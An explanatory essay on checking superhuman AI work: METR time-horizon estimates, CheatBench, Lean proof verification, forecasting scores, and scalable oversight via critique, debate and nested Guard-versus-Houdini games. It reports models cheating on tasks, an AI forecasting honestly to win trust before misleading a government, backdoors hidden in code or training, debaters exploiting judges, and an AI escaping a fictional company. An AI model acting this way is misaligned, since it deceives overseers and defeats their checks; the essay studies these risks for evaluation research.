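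Which estimate is most accurate depends on what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. If it cheated only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, METR's usual practice of counting cheating runs as failures gives the right answer. If it cheated because that was quicker, this practice understates its ability. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate, which counts cheating runs as successes, includes skill at finding exploits. That skill matters to someone worried about cyberattacks, but it isn't what the tasks were meant to measure.

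METR also has to catch the cheating. It searches the runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review whatever is flagged. Undetected cheating counts as success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

Reviewers must then decide what the rules were. Phan and colleagues give the example of a model that looks up an existing proof, which is ordinary help if the user just wants a proof but cheating if the user asked for independent work. In CheatBench, their collection of tasks with built-in temptations, overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. A task's wording can greatly affect how often models cheat. Cheating fell sharply on one chess task when Phan's team asked models to demonstrate their chess ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms.

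A claim about a model's capability can thus depend on a claim about its alignment. METR could have measured Sol's abilities much more precisely if it had been able to rely on Sol to follow the rules.

METR still concluded, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. That is reasonable evidence for a model that appears to be an ordinary step forward. But a trend is least informative about a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the kind of model safety testers most need to detect.

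### Wrong answers and different set-ups

Tests with fixed answers depend on the people who wrote the answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version in June 2026, and the page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes errors in 42% of all the problems.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 problems out of 100. A weak model that solves 20 problems will be marked wrong about 81 times, and only about one of those marks will be unfair. A strong model that solves 98 will be marked wrong about 7 times, and about 5 of those marks will be due to errors in the key. Someone who assumes the key is right will badly misjudge what the strong model can't do, and will struggle to tell it apart from an even better one.

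Epoch's correction shows that people can repair a test after they learn it is flawed. A strong model can help, because when its answer differs from the key, an expert can work through both. This gets harder when the expert can't follow the model's solution, unless a program such as Lean can check it.

A score can also change with the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. As the foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness meant for comparing models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features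 that OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task.

Both scores are correct, but the first is a better guide to how Astra compares with its rivals, and the second to what Astra can do with suitable tools. The testing set-up often has a much smaller effect than this. When METR ran its older tasks on two testing platforms, o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other.

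A tester using only the standard harness would have seen Astra fail more than a third of the test and might have concluded that it couldn't solve those puzzles. Success on an uncontaminated test proves that a system can do something, but failure may only mean that nobody has found the right set-up yet. Developers often need to claim that a model *can't* do something, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. Such claims get weaker as models improve, because there are more tasks that a model can almost do and might manage with a better harness.

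### Writing harder tests

METR responded to its 16-hour ceiling by writing a new suite with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

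So the ceiling in May was a limit of one set of tasks, and METR was able to raise it. But at that pace, a suite that comfortably measures a week-long time horizon will need to measure a month-long one in about eight months. METR would have to pay people to work on a task for months to find out how long it takes, or rely on experts' guesses.

Longer tests don't always require knowing how long a person would take. If a model writes a working program that no earlier model could write, the program is evidence of a new ability. A solution to a problem that no human has solved can also be evidence, as long as someone can check it. Such results show that a model can do particular things, but not how its ability compares with a person's.

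METR also added tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results give a fuller picture of AI ability, but they depend on human judgment. METR's researchers can recognise a poor evaluation today, but they might find it harder to score one better than any they could design themselves.

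Some outcomes have no maximum score. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", which compares how much people and AI systems must spend to achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best models added speedups of about 1% and 1.5% to an already highly optimised program, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anyone with the right hardware can time the training, and this measurement would work just as well for a superhuman system. The comparison with people is much less reliable, because METR based its estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 for a 1% speedup, on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

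### Comparing models with each other

Testers can also compare models with one another instead of with humans, as Elo ratings do for game engines. If one model solves more problems than another under the same conditions, it is probably better at that kind of problem, regardless of who wrote the problems or how well people would do on them.

Measuring how much better one model is than another is much harder than ranking them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can rank models but have no constant unit. One extra point on a test might reflect a huge advance or a trivial one, whereas one extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. He concludes that scores alone can't show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. This would weaken many confident claims about acceleration, though the rankings would mostly still hold.

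The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses *item-response theory*, as METR's method in effect does. In this theory, a model's chance of passing a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and statisticians estimate both from the results. Unlike METR, Epoch doesn't tie difficulty to how long humans take, so it can include tests that no human has been timed on. However, its points have no meaning outside the index, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any of the predictions.

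An index like this is harder to outgrow than a single test because Epoch can add harder tests as models master the easier ones. It also depends less on any one flawed answer key. But combining tests doesn't remove a bias they share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

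People often convert the index back into human time. In the models that METR measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so a forecaster can estimate the time horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested. For the strongest models, this requires extrapolating beyond the range where anyone has confirmed the pattern.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. He found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The index's estimates were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert who already knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for a tenfold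 difference, the estimates would be three or four times too long. Real work is also messier than a test, so both sets of figures may be accurate for the tasks they cover.

An index can still show that progress has sped up, even when its points mean nothing in human terms. METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Few people can settle the disagreement. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their report, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary.

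## How are superhuman results in mathematics and science checked?

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to take its most important evidence on trust. By contrast, anyone with a powerful enough computer can check a Lean proof without understanding it or trusting whoever wrote it. But people usually want to know more about a mathematical result than Lean can check.

### What Lean checks

Every theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which expresses the claim, and a *proof*. Lean expands the proof into a long series of very small steps. A short program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a "small trusted kernel" that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether it came from a careful professor or an AI that would cheat if it could.

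The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project since 2024 to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem is that if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c. That statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

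That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the author required c to be smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, since aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. An AI could prove it in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the proof.

A Lean expert can usually catch such slips in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean experts have carefully checked. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement in Lean relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions.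 Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

He considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because an error in defining one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

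Lean can also have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers about the same piece of text, which created a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug wasn't in the kernel, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one that relied on the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Buzzard mentions another bug that did affect Lean's soundness, so it helps to use several checkers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and the Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

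Evaluators may also need help from the company whose work they are checking. Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. When Buzzard tried to check it, his computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

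### How people checked the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for Lean, because experts had already written and vetted the statement as part of Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the other checks. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an export with no executable code, in case the original files had been written to defeat the checks.

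MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof could now be wrong only through a very strange coincidence of errors.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and have won general acceptance among mathematicians. Mathematicians may not accept the proof until they understand it, and Lean does little to help with that. Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but he has not released them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo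 has published a draft to help his colleagues understand the methods.

### A Lean proof that didn't match the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of Clay's prize problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

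Writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI has made proofs harder to read, but it has also made formal proofs, the best check in mathematics, much easier to write. This is good evidence for the view that checking tools will keep up with the models, at least where a formal check exists.

OpenAI's proof applies an outside force to the fluid, which Clay's official problem statement explicitly allows in the two versions that ask for a blowup. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted whether the result met Clay's criteria. On 11 September Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number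 puzzle & fluid equations*.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

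If Hansen is right, people can rely on the result. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true is reading an argument that Lean's kernel never checked. She could find a mistake in that argument without casting doubt on the theorem, or accept a bad argument because she has heard that Lean verified it.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a blowup with no outside force. They posted a 79-page paper on 20 November, but nobody else can fully check the result until they release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. They say the file will follow.

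### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results may contain errors. It promises to fix any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

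About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to the repository's own figures, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Buzzard says around 45% of the papers have at least some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it released the collection before some formalisations were complete. He expects the remaining code to pass his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

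The results without Lean code depend on expert readers. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of an earlier set of research problems that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Within two days of the October release, experts had found a significant error, which Buzzard describes as a sign error, that led to the withdrawal of three papers. None of the three had Lean code. Other papers needed corrections for faults that invalidated their conclusions.

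Nobody knows how many of the 722 papers an expert has read closely, so the three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about the papers that Lean hasn't checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

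Formalising the rest of mathematics would help, but doing it quickly has its own risks. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Unchecked definitions such as Axiom's are one way this could happen, since every later theorem that used a wrong definition would inherit the mistake.

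OpenAI has made at least one claim that outsiders can't yet examine. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another of Clay's prize problems. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

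### A correct theorem and a claim about the model

Even if every manuscript were correct, that wouldn't establish how well OpenAI's model does mathematics. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Lean can't check this claim about the model's capability, because a proof looks the same whether the model found it alone or with a great deal of help. OpenAI hasn't released the prompts. Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

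OpenAI turned to open problems after its model had saturated the company's existing mathematics tests. If an expert states such a problem in Lean, Lean's kernel can check the proof without an answer key.

The score still depends on how the problems were chosen. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Some of the problems are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did choose some of the problems, its success rate would be a poor guide to how well it would do on problems people choose. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

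### Who found it first?

Lean can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, it had found solutions that others had already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution.

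OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* provided a Lean certificate for each of ten results that an early version of Astra produced in August 2026. The company initially said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade. But experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

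A single earlier paper can refute a claim that a proof is new. Confirming the claim requires someone to search the literature and judge how much the proof owes to earlier ideas. AI could make the search easier, since GPT-5 was good at finding papers that Bloom had missed, but experts would still have to make that judgment.

Credit for Navier–Stokes is even harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for almost a year and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and says he got no answer, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

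OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. In its announcement, it said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It has also said that an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". That is a stronger claim than the announcement's statement about data, and outsiders can't check either. Mathematicians can compare the two sides' proofs, which OpenAI says differ significantly, but a different proof could still have started from a borrowed idea.

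### Experiments

Scientists learn by experiment whether a theory fits the world. If someone proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that they predict infinite speeds, this would show that the equations stop describing water properly at that point, because real water never moves infinitely fast. Many physicists already assume that Yang–Mills theory is sound because its predictions match their measurements, even though mathematicians don't yet have a proof they accept.

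Like Lean, an experiment can check work that the evaluator doesn't understand. If an AI designs a material by reasoning that no chemist can follow, a laboratory can still make it and measure its strength. But this could take months, whereas Lean checked the Riemann proof in a day. Someone also has to decide which of the AI's many designs are worth making, and a surprising measurement may have several explanations. The more of the AI's reasoning chemists understand, the better they can choose designs and interpret measurements.

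### Forecasts and advice

For some kinds of superhuman work, neither a proof nor an experiment will be available in time. Suppose an AI advises a government to sign an arms treaty, for reasons the government's diplomats can't fully assess. It might take thirty years to find out whether the treaty made the country safer.

Forecasts that resolve soon are much easier to check. One common measure is the *Brier score*, which for a single forecast is

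(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the AI gives a 70% chance that a rival country will test a missile by December, it scores 0.09 if the test happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

One forecast shows very little, but an evaluator can collect and score many without knowing anything about missiles. If events that the AI rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, its average Brier score on them will be about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. After roughly 80 independent forecasts, that gap would be twice the typical random error in the average.

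Advice is harder to score because it compares two futures, and only one of them happens. Suppose an AI estimates that the chance of war in the next decade is 10% if a government signs a treaty and 20% if it doesn't. If the government signs, nobody will find out whether the 20% estimate was right. Even the 10% estimate will be hard to judge, since a decade of peace would be 90% likely if the AI is right and 80% likely if the treaty makes no difference. For some policies, researchers can get around this by randomly choosing which towns try them first, but they can't repeat a country's decision to sign a treaty.

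The government could ask the AI for short-term forecasts, such as whether the other side will admit inspectors within six months. A good record on these would give some reason to trust its longer-term reasoning. But an AI might be good at predicting inspections and bad at predicting wars, and an AI trying to mislead the government could forecast honestly for years to earn its trust. Consistency checks like those on chess engines could expose advice that contradicts itself, but not bad advice that is consistent.

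People may also disagree about what the treaty was supposed to achieve. Even after thirty years, historians could agree on the facts and still argue about whether the country gave up too much for peace. A company that claims its model gives better strategic advice than the best diplomats would therefore have to rely largely on diplomats' opinions.

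## Can AI assistance keep human evaluators accurate?

The diplomats could ask a second AI to look for weaknesses in the first one's advice. Much of scalable oversight works this way. It assumes that *evaluation is easier than generation*, meaning that judging work takes less effort or skill than producing it. If that is true, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage when checking the work of an AI as capable as her assistant.

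### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike's main defence of the premise that evaluation is easier than generation is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that anyone can see who is winning a football match, though few people can play well, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He adds that most computer scientists believe there is a large class of formal problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

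He thinks the premise holds for research too. He estimates that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions. Kirgis and colleagues use similar figures to show how inconsistent reviewers are. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The reviews therefore contained real information, but less than the 77% suggests, and two committees can also agree on a wrong verdict.

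Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This shows how much depends on judging being easier, but it isn't evidence that judging is easier.

Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them without a laboratory, and many supplements lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. His most serious caveat concerns work designed to fool the evaluator. For example, an attacker who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. Reviewers may also be unable to run suspicious code safely to see what it does. In that case, he says, it could be easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it.

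John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the premise more broadly in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get similarly flawed work, because they don't know what to look for.

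One reader replied that shoppers only need products that make their lives better, and that popular products often contain clever ideas the buyer would never have thought of. Both sides can be right, because a refrigerator with an unnoticed fault is still far better than one its owner could build, while such a fault could make a method for controlling a dangerous AI useless.

Leike proposes having an AI assistant point out faults that human evaluators miss. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he notes that a programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program but can easily confirm one if someone tells her which line fails and on what input. This works for any flaw the assistant finds and can explain, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

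### Critique

In the simplest form of assistance, one AI writes a critique of another's work and a person decides whether the criticism is right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written to add subtle bugs, and recorded what each bug was. They were asked to use only bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
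2. AI models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rated them, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention.
3. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs deliberately added to code than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, which is a modest benefit, since 50% would mean that the help made no difference.

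CriticGPT also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. So even in 2024, the person's main contribution was to reject false alarms.

McAleese's team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who could see the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that CriticGPT found real errors that people had missed, though its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers of problems that didn't exist. The code in the main tests was short, and the team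 did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are common in real software and harder to explain.

In his interview with Leike, Filan raised the worry that training on people's ratings might produce critiques that only sound good, and that people who relied on those critiques would then train the next critic badly too. The added bugs reduce this risk because the contractors know what the critic should find, but they can't know about every real bug.

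Leike told Filan that researchers can measure part of the problem through the *discriminator-critique gap*. They train a model to tell good answers from flawed ones, then check how often the same model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. The gap is large if the model detects many flaws that it doesn't mention. In 2022 Leike's team found a surprisingly small gap, but it did not shrink as models grew. Even a gap of zero would not rule out flaws that the model can't detect.

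According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps up therefore depends on which effect grows faster.

### Debate

A person who reads a critique sees only one side of the argument. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question. The AIs take turns arguing and attacking each other's arguments, and a weaker judge, either a person or an AI, picks the winner. Developers can also train the debaters by rewarding the winner. The researchers hoped that the honest debater could point to the weakest step in a false argument, so the judge would have to check only that step.

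*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on debate, which have had mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had stronger models debate using a text that weaker judges couldn't see. The debates helped the judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But these judges lacked information, whereas someone judging a superhuman system may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

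Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Superhuman debaters would meet that condition, so debate may have fallen short in the earlier study partly because the debaters knew little more than their judges.

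Carro's team tested debate without a hidden text on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

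This is good evidence that hearing both sides can correct false beliefs. But people who saw a debate still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own statistical test gives no reason to think the increase was more than chance.

Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may have been due to chance. This matters because training requires far more judgments than people can make, so most judges would have to be AI models.

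Carro's team cites two other results from 2026 on debate as a training method. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less cheating for reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

In another approach, described in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by 27.5% in the best case. It requires less skill from the judge than a contest between AIs does, but it would be vulnerable if both AIs tried to hide the same thing.

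### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate may fail if a dishonest debater makes an argument so long or complicated that its opponent can't find the mistake, even though it can tell that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In one example from Leike's essay, a debater can easily claim that a huge number is prime. The opponent may know from a statistical test that it isn't, but refuting the claim directly would require finding a divisor, which can be much harder.

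Leike replies that the opponent could explain the statistical test to the judge, who could accept the result as evidence. If an AI has only an intuition, he would have an assistant point out the missing evidence and then reject the work, even if the intuition was right. This rule protects the evaluator, but people would have to give up some of the abilities that made the AI superhuman. For example, they would have to reject an AI's predictions of a new drug's effects if it couldn't explain them, even if it predicted those effects better than any biologist. Leike thinks this loss may be acceptable for alignment research, because an AI alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in a market.

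Later debate protocols try to handle obfuscated arguments without giving up so much. In *prover–estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one AI (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) says how likely each is to be true. The estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw. In a simplified example, if it gives each step of a 100-step argument a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being sound. The prover can then challenge one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

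The case for this protocol is mainly mathematical and depends on assumptions about the arguments, such as that tiny changes in the estimates don't sharply change the conclusion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* argues that a "verification gap" remains.

### Measuring oversight against the gap in ability

In a 2023 talk, Leike described how assistance might extend to tasks far beyond human ability. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone. With its help they evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat the process. He warned that people would soon reach tasks where they could not easily tell whether to trust the assistant. A model might also detect when a task is too hard for its supervisors to check and behave differently there.

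*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how likely such a chain is to work. In the study, AI overseers called Guards tried to catch or stop other models called Houdinis. The researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini in four games and gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. As in chess, the difference between two opponents' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

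The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of the rising section measures how much a gain in general ability helps each side.

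In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the Guard's chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard has a 60% chance of successfully overseeing a much stronger model directly, but an 80% chance at each of two smaller steps. Both steps succeed 64% of the time, slightly more often than direct oversight. The table shows the researchers' estimates for a total gap of 400 Chatbot Arena points, using the number of steps that gives the best odds. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

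| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group by discussion and voting | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
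| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Helps Guards, has little effect on Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimated success rate than the other games, but it also has a higher baseline, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time and a Guard who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the strongest model in the chain becomes more capable, with debate's levelling off near 50%.

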